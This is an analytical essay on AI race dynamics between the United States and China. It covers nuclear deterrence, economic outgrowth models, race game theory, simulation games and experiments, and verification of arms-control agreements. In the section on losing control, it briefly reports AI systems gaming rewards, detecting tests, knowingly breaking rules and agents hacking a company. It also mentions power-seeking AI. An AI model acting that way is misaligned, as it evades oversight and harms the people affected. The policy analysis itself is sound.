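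A self-sustaining loop at one American company should also make its lead grow. The gaps measured by Epoch AI and CAISI show no sign of such growth, and a change in scoring method partly explains the wider gap in November. But these comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test, and a developer could be further ahead with a system it has kept private.

### Whether AI could defeat nuclear weapons

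*An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, considers whether superintelligence might produce a "wonder weapon" that could override cyber defences, disable enemy command systems and outwit any opponent. Hendrycks and Khoja think speed would be the greater advantage, because a country with far better AI could keep developing and fielding new weapons before its rivals had countered the previous ones.

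AI already gives armed forces a large advantage in some conventional wars. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026) reports that American planners used the Pentagon's Maven system and Anthropic's Claude to help select more than 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours in February 2026. In earlier tests, a team of 20 people using Maven matched a 2,000-person targeting operation from the 2003 Iraq war. But Iran could not threaten to destroy American cities in return.

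The political scientist James Fearon argues that a country that can threaten to use nuclear weapons would remain very hard to conquer, even for an opponent with AGI. His chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. He points to North Korea, which has 7% of America's population and a minuscule economy. Before nuclear weapons, a determined great power could have overrun such a country unless another great power protected it. Today the United States can't safely invade North Korea, even though it has thousands more warheads.

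To escape this threat, the leader would have to destroy its rival's nuclear weapons before launch or stop nearly all of them afterwards. Destroying them means finding submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stocks, and hitting them all at about the same time. If the attacker had an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 100 weapons, the chance of destroying them all would be only about 37%. Fearon adds that the attack would depend on thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could test in realistic conditions, so even a very capable AI could not give a leader a trustworthy estimate of success.

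The target can also make the attack harder by adding decoys and disconnecting its launch systems from outside networks. It could put missile submarines in large inland lakes, beyond the reach of enemy vessels. If the attacker built a near-perfect missile shield, the target could smuggle small bombs into the attacker's country instead. Russia has already worked on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

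Fearon compares a conventional war between great powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a nuclear crisis to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A weaker country defending its survival may bid higher than a stronger one that cares less about the outcome.

These countermeasures take time, and a sufficiently fast intelligence explosion might not leave enough of it. But the attacker would also need time to build, test and deploy its new weapons. Rendall and colleagues object, more fundamentally, that people trying to guess whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon answers that we can't discuss policy if we may assume superintelligence has any ability at all. He makes a strong case that a leading country could not count on a disarming strike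 succeeding, though he can't rule out that it would.

Nuclear weapons don't protect every country or every interest. Only nine states have them, and Fearon accepts that AI could help a country seize territory from a non-nuclear opponent, or land that a nuclear-armed opponent doesn't consider vital. Power could therefore become much more concentrated without anyone dominating the world.

### Outgrowing everyone else

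A country might also come to dominate without attacking anyone, by outgrowing the rest of the world. Suppose it starts with 26% of world output, roughly the American share, and AI raises its growth to 30% a year while the rest of the world grows at 3%. The ratio of its output to everyone else's starts at 26/74 and rises each year by a factor of 1.30/1.03, or about 1.26. The country would produce half of world output (a ratio of 1) after about 4.5 years and 90% (a ratio of 9) after about 14.

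The result depends heavily on how long the rest of the world stays slow, as the same calculation shows with other growth rates:

| Growth in the rest of the world | Leader passes 50% | Leader passes 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 3% a year throughout | 4.5 years | 14 years |
| 15% a year throughout | 8.5 years | 26 years |
| 3% for three years, then 30% | Never; stops at 41% | Never |
| 3% for seven months, then 30% | Never; stops at 29% | Never |

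The last case is closest to the present gap between American and Chinese models. If everyone else's growth took off seven months after the leader's, the leader would gain only about three percentage points of world output.

According to Forethought, the leader might keep growing faster even after others have the same technology. With AGI and capable robots, a country could spend its output on making more workers, which would produce more output to spend on still more workers. In Forethought's simple model, output after t years is Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is the starting output and k is a constant. The growth rate is k times current output, so a larger economy grows faster than a smaller one.

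For example, suppose a country with 60% of world output initially grows at 3% a year. If the other 40% acts as a single economy, it initially grows at 2% in the model. The leader's share reaches 75% after 25 years and 93% after 32 years, when its economy is growing by 75% a year. Output becomes infinite soon afterwards, so the formula could describe only a limited period. Forethought also acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

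Trade changes who counts as the leader in this model. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If all other countries traded freely with each other, they would act as one larger economy and outgrow it, so a single country would first need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. This estimate works if the eightfold rise applies to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, because a share of a quarter can't rise eightfold. The United States and its allies together already have more than half of world output.

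No country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, depend on suppliers in several countries. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a sudden end to trade cuts output everywhere to a third of its previous level. A country whose output doubled every year could recover quickly, though it might prefer to loosen its trade ties gradually.

Physical limits are another obstacle. An economy growing at 30% a year is about 39 times larger after 14 years. The United States uses roughly a sixth of the world's energy, so if its energy use grew at the same rate, it would need more than six times the world's current use. Better technology could reduce that need, but power stations, mines and factories would still take time to build. Forethought suggests that after AGI the stock of machines and buildings might double in about a year, which would permit even faster growth, but it bases that estimate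 on machines nobody has built yet.

Space could eventually ease these limits, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. A country that claimed most of the solar system's resources while it was far ahead could keep its advantage after others had caught up technologically. This is the most speculative part of the argument, because rivals would have strong reasons to contest its claim to those resources.

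### Theft, copying and catching up

Forethought thinks the most convincing objection to its argument is that rivals can copy the leader. Countries such as Japan and China grew quickly by adopting technology that others had invented, and AI developers do the same. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph showing that answers improved when the model used more computing power to produce them. The graph alone made it much easier for others to build similar systems. Rivals can also hack a company, recruit its staff as spies, train on the outputs of any model it sells, or take apart a robot they have bought.

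Späth describes a "rubber-band dynamic", in which open models repeatedly catch up with the frontier within months. How long that continues depends on whether leading companies can stop others from copying their models. He still thinks the United States and China are in a contest with a single winner, because the best models, compute and talent are so important, but his own evidence on copying makes that less certain.

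Ordinary business would spread the technology too. German companies have factories and skilled workers, and American AI companies would compete to sell them advice on building better machines. If that competition were strong enough, the Germans could keep most of the profit as well as the factories. To stop this, the US government would have to forbid many profitable sales. Forethought doubts that Americans would accept shutting out other democracies, though it can imagine a group of allies shutting out authoritarian countries. It also suggests that a small group that had seized power in a coup might be able to block the sales by using obedient AI systems to control the economy. A country might therefore need unusually concentrated power at home before it could dominate the world economically.

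One commenter in a LessWrong discussion of the essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects leaks to become rare once AI systems do the research. A project with no human researchers has nobody for a foreign agency to recruit, and its advanced AI could help keep hackers out. The commenter also thinks it would be easy to stop the AI systems from leaking secrets, but this is less convincing because Rendall and colleagues cite systems that have knowingly broken rules meant to constrain them. A rival could also try to steal the model itself, which would give it the AI researchers as well as their findings.

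### Invention and diffusion

Being first may also matter less than people assume, even when nobody steals anything. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that technologies with many uses, such as electricity and computers, shift economic power mainly through diffusion. The country that spreads them widely gains the most, though this can take decades. Spreading them this way depends less on a few brilliant inventors than on a large supply of engineers and technicians who can adapt the technology to ordinary businesses.

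Ding uses past industrial revolutions as evidence. In the late nineteenth century Germany excelled in chemistry, but the United States became the leading economy. He attributes this partly to America's large pool of mechanical engineers, who helped spread machine-based manufacturing across many industries. In the 1980s many Americans expected Japan to overtake them because it was strong in consumer electronics and memory chips. It never did, and Ding argues that the United States was better at spreading computers through the economy. On this view, it matters that both the United States and China trail many smaller countries in AI use.

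Fearon, writing for Perry World House, gives a reason to expect delays even though AGI could do much of the engineers' work itself and so might spread faster than earlier technologies. A new weapon or production method requires thousands of small decisions by people and organizations with conflicting interests, and an AI system can't settle those conflicts by calculation. He suspects that the greatest military gains would go to whichever country best used AGI to make its defence industry more efficient, and that success in this would depend more on the country's government and society than on the AI.

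### Would rivals sabotage the leader?

Rivals might also act before anyone could find out whether a lead would last. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states would respond to any aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Schmidt and Wang had both helped promote the idea that nations are in an AI race.

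Under this kind of deterrence, a state would watch its rivals for signs of dangerous progress, especially fully automated AI research. If it saw them, it would first warn the rival and then take stronger measures, which could range from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. A rival that expects this has a reason to hold back or accept inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja think such sabotage would work because data centres are too large and hot to hide easily, security at most AI companies is poor, and a few suppliers make the best chips. The threat is to stop a project before it succeeds, rather than to punish an attack afterwards as in nuclear deterrence.

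Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. Iskander Rehman of RAND and his colleagues argue that a government that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well keep going. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a government that did so would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow it down and reveal its intentions. Their reply is reasonable, but it implies that sabotage might only delay a determined country.

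Another critic, David Abecassis, argues that self-improving AI might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months or years. A slower process would give rivals more time to sabotage the leader, but also more time to copy it, which weakens the case that the leader would gain lasting dominance.

Rehman's group and Jason Ross Arnold both warn that poor information could also lead a government to attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja say any race to superintelligence carries this danger, and that inspections and clear warnings would reduce it. But those measures need the rival's cooperation, which is hardest to get when each side suspects the other of seeking total dominance.

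Sabotage also depends on what leaders believe. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reviews the conditions that deterrence would need. The first is that China expects to be almost totally disempowered if only the United States has superintelligence, meaning that the Communist Party would fall or China would stop being a great power. The *Qiushi* article is little evidence of that, because it focuses on losing control of AI. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless, but they think a government might take that risk if it could see an intelligence explosion under way.

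In another chapter of the Perry World House collection, Karl Mueller argues that leaders' expectations about AGI matter more for the risk of war than how fast it arrives. Chinese leaders would have less reason to attack an American project if they shared Fearon's confidence in nuclear weapons, but they might attack if they believed, even falsely, that the first country to build superintelligence would rule the others.

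## Why rivals take risks that neither wants

Leaders who expect the winner of an AI race to rule the losers have a reason to hurry, even if they think hurrying is dangerous. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, helps explain how two sensible governments could both take a risk that neither wants.

Suppose two countries can each race or hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had held back. In a trust dilemma, each would rather hold back as long as the other does, and races only because it fears the other will. Countries in a trust dilemma mainly need to convince each other that they will hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, a country gains by breaking its word, so promises alone won't stop the race. In both cases, the countries tend to settle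 into a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which neither can gain by changing only its own.

### When safety costs speed

Much of the later work on AI races builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

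A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If all n teams choose the same safety level, each has a 1/n chance of winning. Now let one team cut its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. A win by this team is worth s to it and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so it gains se whenever it wins in a rival's place. The expected gain is therefore ε × se/µ. But the team would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those cases its AI is now more likely to fail, which costs it ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost, at

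s = µ/(en).

The chance of disaster is then 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. More enmity raises the chance, because overtaking a rival is worth more. More teams raise it too, because a team that would rarely win loses little by making its project riskier. A higher µ lowers it, because skill then matters more than skimping on safety.

The calculation changes if every team knows every other team's capability. Suppose the runner-up trails by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up must drop to s − Δ to catch up. Winning that way is worth s − Δ to the runner-up, and letting the leader win is worth s − se, where e is the level of enmity. The runner-up therefore gives up if s is at most Δ/e, so the leader can't choose a higher safety level without being challenged. With full enmity (e = 1) and a gap of 0.2, the leader's safety level is only 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster.

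The table gives the chance of disaster from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas when µ is 2.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

These figures are not forecasts. The model assumes that a team taking no precautions is certain to cause a disaster, and nobody knows the right values of µ and e for real developers.

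In the table, more information raises the risk because teams that know they are weak, or know they are in a close race, have a reason to gamble. But with two teams, µ of 1 and enmity of 0.5, more information lowers the risk, from 56% if each team knows only its own capability to 42% if everyone knows everything. More teams can also make the race safer. If µ is 6, enmity is 0.5 and teams know only their own capability, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 2% to 0.5%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

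In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers knew almost nothing about their capabilities, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Public rankings now give developers a fair idea of how close their rivals are, though companies still keep some systems private. More secrecy would usually lower the risk in the model, but Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that it would also make trust harder to build.

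### To race or to pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues apply similar reasoning in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) to two states that must each decide whether to race to superintelligence or pause to make it safe. The main difference is their assumption that a disaster can be far worse than losing everything to the rival. They conclude that a moratorium could be in each state's own interest. Their paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors hold posts at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely.

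The model has a leader and a laggard. The leader's advantage is Δ, and σ measures how uncertain the contest is. If both sides pause, the leader's chance of eventually winning is

P = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)),

where exp(x) means 2.718 to the power x. A state that races has safety level s, which the authors set at 0.85, so its superintelligence would cause a catastrophe 15% of the time. A state that pauses is completely safe. Racing alone raises the leader's chance of winning to P/(P + (1 − P)exp(−B)), where B = (1 − s)/σ is the boost from cutting corners. If only the laggard races, the leader's chance falls to P/(P + (1 − P)exp(B)).

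If Δ and σ are both 0.1, B is 1.5. The leader then wins about 73% of the time if both countries pause, 92% if only the leader races and 38% if only the laggard races. If both race, their boosts cancel out and the leader's chance is again 73%. Both countries have then accepted a 15% chance of catastrophe without changing either one's chance of winning.

Whether they do this depends on the payoffs. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If W is 0, losing is as good as winning, and if W is 1, the winner takes everything. A catastrophe costs both sides C. Suppose C is 1, so that a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, and let W grow:

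| Winner's advantage W | Leader's best choice | Laggard's best choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.14 | Pause | Pause | Both pause |
| 0.14 to 0.38 | Pause | Do what the leader does | Both pause |
| 0.38 to 0.53 | Do what the laggard does | Do what the leader does | Both pause or both race |
| Above 0.53 | Do what the laggard does | Race | Both race |

In the third row, the countries face a trust dilemma. In the last row, the laggard would race even if the leader had paused. At W = 0.6, for example, pausing alongside the leader gives the laggard a 27% chance of a payoff of 1 and a 73% chance of 0.4, an average of 0.56. If it races alone, it wins 62% of the time and gets 0.4 the rest of the time. A win is worth 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7 on average, after allowing for catastrophes, so the laggard's average payoff rises to 0.59.

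The leader does not want to race, but it then races too, because racing gives it 0.56 and pausing alone would give it 0.50. Both sides end up worse off than if both had paused. The leader gets 0.56 instead of 0.84, and the laggard gets 0.33 instead of 0.56. The laggard raced to gain 0.03, but it lost that gain once the leader responded.

The more power the winner would gain over the loser, the larger W is, and the worse a catastrophe must be before both sides hold back. In this example, the laggard will pause alongside the leader only if C is at least 3.79W − 1. If the winner takes everything, the catastrophe must be almost 2.8 times as bad as winning is good. Anything that credibly protected the loser's independence would lower W and weaken the reason to race. Claims that the winner will dominate the world forever strengthen that reason if rivals believe them, even if the claims are false.

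A government that expected a 15% chance of human extinction would probably put C far above 2.8 and pause. If governments race anyway, it may be because their leaders don't believe the risk is that large. Roussel and colleagues think official concern is growing, citing the first AI safety summit, new government safety institutes and President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump has since revoked. But leaders who come to fear AI because they expect it to be extremely powerful may also raise their estimate of what the winner would gain.

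Changing the other assumptions can change the result. If the leader's advantage doubles to 0.2 while W stays at 0.6 and C at 1, the leader pauses even though the laggard races, because the leader still has a 62% chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion". If uncertainty doubles instead, both countries pause, because cutting corners then improves the odds of winning by less. That agrees with the 2013 model, in which the race is often safer when the competitors know less.

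The model makes pausing look better than it might be in practice. In the model, a pause sacrifices no medicines, growth or income, and it removes all danger. One of the two sides also always builds superintelligence eventually, because their chances of winning add up to 100%. The pause is therefore closer to a period of safety work than to a lasting ban, so a government can't use the model to judge whether it would be better never to build superintelligence.

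### Tabletop races

People playing governments and companies in simulation games have often taken the risks that the models predict. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams represent the United States, China and two technology companies, and each turn covers two years. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort between making AI more capable and making it safer. Teams can keep these decisions secret. A facilitator then works out what happens, using dice where the outcome is uncertain.

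Most of the 43 sessions had 8 to 12 players, and at least 39 included players with expert knowledge of AI or its governance. Companies almost always began to race when research was public. They often told governments that safety was important while neglecting it themselves. In nearly every game, the facilitator asked any team about to release a system as transformative as AGI whether it wanted to wait, but no team ever waited because of an immediate safety concern.

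In quite a few games, the country that was behind attacked the leader to stop it. Sometimes it did so even though the leader had done careful safety work, because it feared that the leader's values and power would become permanent. The few agreements to slow down or build the technology jointly were fragile. When the facilitator secretly asked each party whether it would comply, at least one party with substantial research capacity usually cheated.

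Players occasionally agreed to pause before reaching AGI, which left time to check that the systems were safe and often prevented a catastrophe. The facilitators came to think it was critical to guarantee that each side could keep its own form of government, because countries without that guarantee had more reason to attack. In the terms of the 2026 model, such a guarantee lowers W. The facilitators also say it would be very hard to enforce, since the country that finished first might break its promise.

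The games are weak evidence about what real governments would do. The facilitators designed the game, ran it and wrote the paper, and they filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 sessions. They built race conditions and fast technical progress into the rules. Most players came from Europe or America, so the Chinese government's apparent concern for safety shows how Westerners played it. The players also had nothing at stake, which may have made them more reckless than a president would be. Even so, many players who already worried about AI safety released the dangerous systems.

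### An experiment with risk

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes a laboratory experiment in which 338 people raced in pairs, each with something to win and lose. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. From the sixth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

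According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026), the player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100, and players who tied shared it. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues later had AI models play the same game.

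In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe get 59 each, but each is tempted to take a risk. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player finishes half a step ahead and earns 110.4, while the other gets 8.6. Even in the 90% version, the chance of a setback is only 10%, so the expected payoff from choosing Unsafe once is about 99.

Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, and that people more willing to take risks would choose Unsafe more often. The data supported neither prediction. Players chose Unsafe about as often at a maximum risk of 90% as at 60%. The opponent's last move was the best predictor of an Unsafe choice. If the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that the player would do so were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high, depending on the statistical model.

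The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step ahead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. That result was barely statistically significant in one model (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent had chosen Safe, the estimated effect was slightly reversed, with players who were further ahead taking more risks. The researchers looked for all these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so other experiments need to confirm them.

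The experiment also differs from a race to superintelligence because its unsafe winners harm only themselves. It is therefore a better test of how people respond to a rival than of how they weigh a danger to everyone. If people outside the experiment also respond to an opponent's last move, there is some hope, because those who copy a risky move may also copy a cautious one.

Pham and colleagues give reasons not to replace human players with AI models. Some of the seven models they tested could recall the rules but miscalculated the payoffs or lost track of who was ahead. Even models that chose Unsafe about equally often reacted differently to their opponents. In races with three to five players, adding rivals had no consistent effect, so these trials don't settle whether more teams make a race riskier.

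### Being overtaken, war and losing control

Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would expose the United States to three dangers: a rival could overtake it, the race could cause a war, and people could lose control of AI. Arms races have long involved the first two, but the third is new.

At most one country can win a race to superintelligence, and the country that starts it may not win. China doesn't yet appear to be competing, but an American sprint to beat China could push it to start.

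War could come through mistakes as well as deliberate attacks. Faster military AI leaves leaders less time to think in a crisis, and a country that is falling behind might hand nuclear launch decisions to machines. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system set a precedent for this. Secret cyberattacks could add to the danger. A government might enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy had already broken into its systems, so both sides could believe they were likely to win. Taiwan, where companies make a large share of the world's advanced chips, is an obvious place for such a crisis. In around a third of the more recent Intelligence Rising games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe, competition for chips was the main reason for Chinese action against the island.

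Losing control would mean that an AI system pursued goals its makers never intended and could stop people from correcting it. Developers train systems with rewards that only approximate what people want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn them. Rendall and colleagues cite reports on a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Developers also can't rely fully on tests, since advanced systems can often detect when someone is testing them. In the 2023 expert survey, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI systems would emerge by 2043, though such systems might still fail to gain power.

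A race would leave less time to solve these problems and draw money and researchers away from safety. It would also encourage secrecy and make it harder for Chinese and American scientists to work together. Each additional developer adds another chance that someone will misjudge the danger. If five developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous system is safe, there is a 41% chance that at least one will go ahead. A 2020 survey counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, and the people running several of them dismissed safety concerns.

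Leaders might knowingly accept these dangers. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that officials could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if they thought the alternative was falling behind. They compare this to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". To such an official, losing is almost as bad as a catastrophe, so a modestly better chance of winning can justify a large risk to everyone.

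### The case for racing

The best argument for racing is that a large lead could make the world safer. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to get well ahead so that it could later use part of its lead to work on safety, particularly during an intelligence explosion. He thought the United States could negotiate an international safety agreement from that strong position.

Both formal models partly support his view. In the 2013 model with full information, the leader can take more precautions when the runner-up is further behind. In the 2026 model, a leader whose advantage doubles can become willing to pause even if its rival keeps racing. A close race is the most dangerous kind in both models, so advocates of racing are right that a bigger lead can allow a country to be more careful.

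A rival's carelessness could strengthen the argument for racing. Roussel and colleagues assume that both countries are equally reckless when they race. In their example, the overall risk of catastrophe is 15% if both race and about 9% if the leader pauses alone. But if the leader's system would fail 5% of the time and the laggard's 30%, and the chances of winning stay the same for simplicity, the overall risk is about 12% if both race and 19% if the leader pauses. A careful leader that paused would then make a catastrophe more likely by leaving the outcome to a reckless rival.

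The argument therefore depends on whether the United States would be much more careful than China. Rendall and colleagues doubt it, saying the Trump administration has shown little concern for aligning superintelligence with human goals. They also think Aschenbrenner assumes too much about China, which would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without starting a war, and then either accept American terms or be overthrown without unacceptable losses. Even if all this happened, an American monopoly could help someone become a dictator at home.

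It is also hard to build a large lead without first going through the dangerous period of close competition. The American lead is still only months, and rivals may speed up in response or steal the leader's work. A country that gains a large lead must then be willing to use up what it worked for. The Intelligence Rising teams had repeated chances to do something similar at the last moment, and none took them.

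The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, objected to a moratorium on the grounds that an American pause would give China an enormous advantage. It cited the Alibaba chief executive's plans for superintelligence. This is a reasonable objection to the United States pausing alone, but it is weaker against a pause that both countries observe and can check, because China would also give up the opportunity.

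Racing can be rational for a country with a careful government and a reckless rival, or for one that would lose a great deal by coming second. But the value of winning has to be large compared with the harm a catastrophe would do. For anyone who thinks a race carries a double-digit chance of human extinction, almost no realistic advantage over China would justify racing.

### States are not single players

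The models treat a country as one person with consistent preferences, but Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that many people inside each country pursue their own interests. An American president has to think about elections every four years, and a decision that helps win one may harm the country later. In Intelligence Rising, a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually damaged trust and disrupted agreements, though this partly reflects how the players imagined Republicans would behave.

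Companies compete with each other as well as with foreign rivals, so a race between two countries can have many more than two competitors. A promise between governments wouldn't remove an American company's reason to beat another American company, so governments would also have to control their own firms. In the simulations, American companies acted without their government's knowledge much more often than Chinese companies did.

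Governments can also act less consistently than the players in a model. In the dispute over selling chips to China, for example, the US has repeatedly loosened its limits, even allowing Nvidia to ship its H200 chips under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the US government has not consistently adopted a racing posture.

In the 2026 model each country chooses once, but real governments can watch each other and change their minds. A country has less to gain from breaking an agreement if it expects its rival to start racing again in response. This deterrent works only if the rival notices early enough to catch up, which would be difficult during an intelligence explosion. Roussel and colleagues also leave out the option of continuing to build AI while spending more on safety, which many governments might prefer to either racing or pausing.

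Leaders may also value victory differently from the people they govern. Suppose the citizens of the trailing country think losing would leave it somewhat poorer and less influential, and put W at 0.4. Their ruler might expect defeat to end his rule, and put W at 0.8. With the other numbers from the worked example, the citizens would want to pause if the leading country did, but the ruler would race regardless. If nobody in the country could overrule him, his personal stake in winning would determine how much risk everyone else faced.

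## Talks and agreements between the United States and China

Two governments that fear an AI race could agree to slow it down. They would have to define what they were limiting, find a way to detect cheating, and give each other a reason to stay in the agreement. The United States and China discussed AI at three summits in 2026. They agreed to keep talking and to set up a channel for warning each other about dangerous incidents, but they have not agreed to limit anything either country builds.

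### Deciding what to limit

Negotiators need to limit something they can count, because no agreed test measures how dangerous an AI system is. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile launchers, partly because satellites could count them. The agreement did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, and both countries later added more.

For AI, the closest equivalent to a launcher is the computation used to train a model, measured in arithmetic operations. President Biden's 2023 order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and European Union law applies extra duties to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵. A developer can estimate this total in advance by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the share of that speed they reach in practice and the length of the run.

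A fixed limit on the computing used to train a model would weaken over time, because better methods achieve the same ability with less computing. If the amount needed halved every year, then after three years developers could stay within the limit and train models that would have required eight times as much computing at the start. Developers can also improve a finished model by letting it work longer on each answer, and a limit on training wouldn't cover that extra computing.

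The form of the limit also affects who gains from it. If the two countries set a ceiling slightly above today's best model, American developers would soon reach it and stop, and Chinese developers could catch up. If they halted all large training runs, the American lead would remain. Washington therefore has a reason to prefer a halt, while Beijing has a reason to prefer a ceiling. Even a halt could help China if its chip factories kept expanding, since its developers would be better equipped when training resumed.

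China already objects to joining nuclear arms control negotiations with the United States and Russia. In November 2026 the three countries' leaders agreed to discuss ways to reduce nuclear risks. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called three-way negotiations neither fair nor realistic while China's arsenal is so much smaller than the other two (*Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026). Chinese officials could object on the same grounds to an AI agreement that preserved the American lead.

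### Detecting cheating

Large data centres are the easiest thing to verify. Satellites can photograph the buildings, power lines and cooling equipment, and can often detect the heat. The table shows why size matters. It assumes that each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, reaches 40% of that speed in practice and needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. Those figures are roughly right for Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022.

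| Number of chips | Power needed | Time to do 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 29 days |
| 20,000 | 28 megawatts | 145 days |
| 5,000 | 7 megawatts | 19 months |

The largest of these sites would use as much electricity as more than 100,000 American homes. The smallest could fit inside an ordinary industrial building, but it would have to stay secret for much longer. If intelligence agencies had a 10% chance of discovering a secret site each month, they would miss a six-month project about 53% of the time and a 19-month project about 14% of the time. Faster new chips help a cheater, who could also divide the work among several small sites, although slow connections between them would make training harder.

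In satellite images, a data centre training a forbidden model may look just like one answering customers' questions, so inspectors would need access to the machines or their records. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of the model during training. Inspectors could then rerun short stretches of training and check that the results matched the developer's records. Both countries would have to trust the chips and the inspectors, and companies would worry about losing their secrets.

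Governments can also count chips as they leave the factory. This works best when a few suppliers make nearly all of them, and China is trying to end its dependence on those suppliers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips because they were developing their own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). American sales records will therefore become a poorer guide to how many chips China has. Inspections would also have to cover other countries, because Chinese companies rent computing power abroad.

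Some violations of an AI agreement would be almost impossible to detect. A trained model is a set of files that someone can copy onto a few drives, and a small team can develop a better training method without a large data centre. Rules for military AI are also hard to check. An inspector might confirm that a weapon has an approval button without learning whether its operators ever withhold approval. Agreements without inspections have sometimes failed badly. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme after signing it.

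### Reasons to stay in

Even good inspections help only if a country that discovers cheating can still respond. Suppose the United States has a seven-month lead when both countries agree to stop training, and one secretly continues for four months. If China cheats, the lead shrinks to three months and the United States still has time to respond, but if the United States cheats, its lead grows to 11 months. China would therefore need earlier warning or some other protection.

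A country is also more likely to comply with an agreement if it would lose something by leaving. The United States could sell China more chips on condition that inspectors could see how China used them, and stop the sales if China broke the agreement. But China would keep the chips it had already bought, which would help it in a race if the agreement collapsed.

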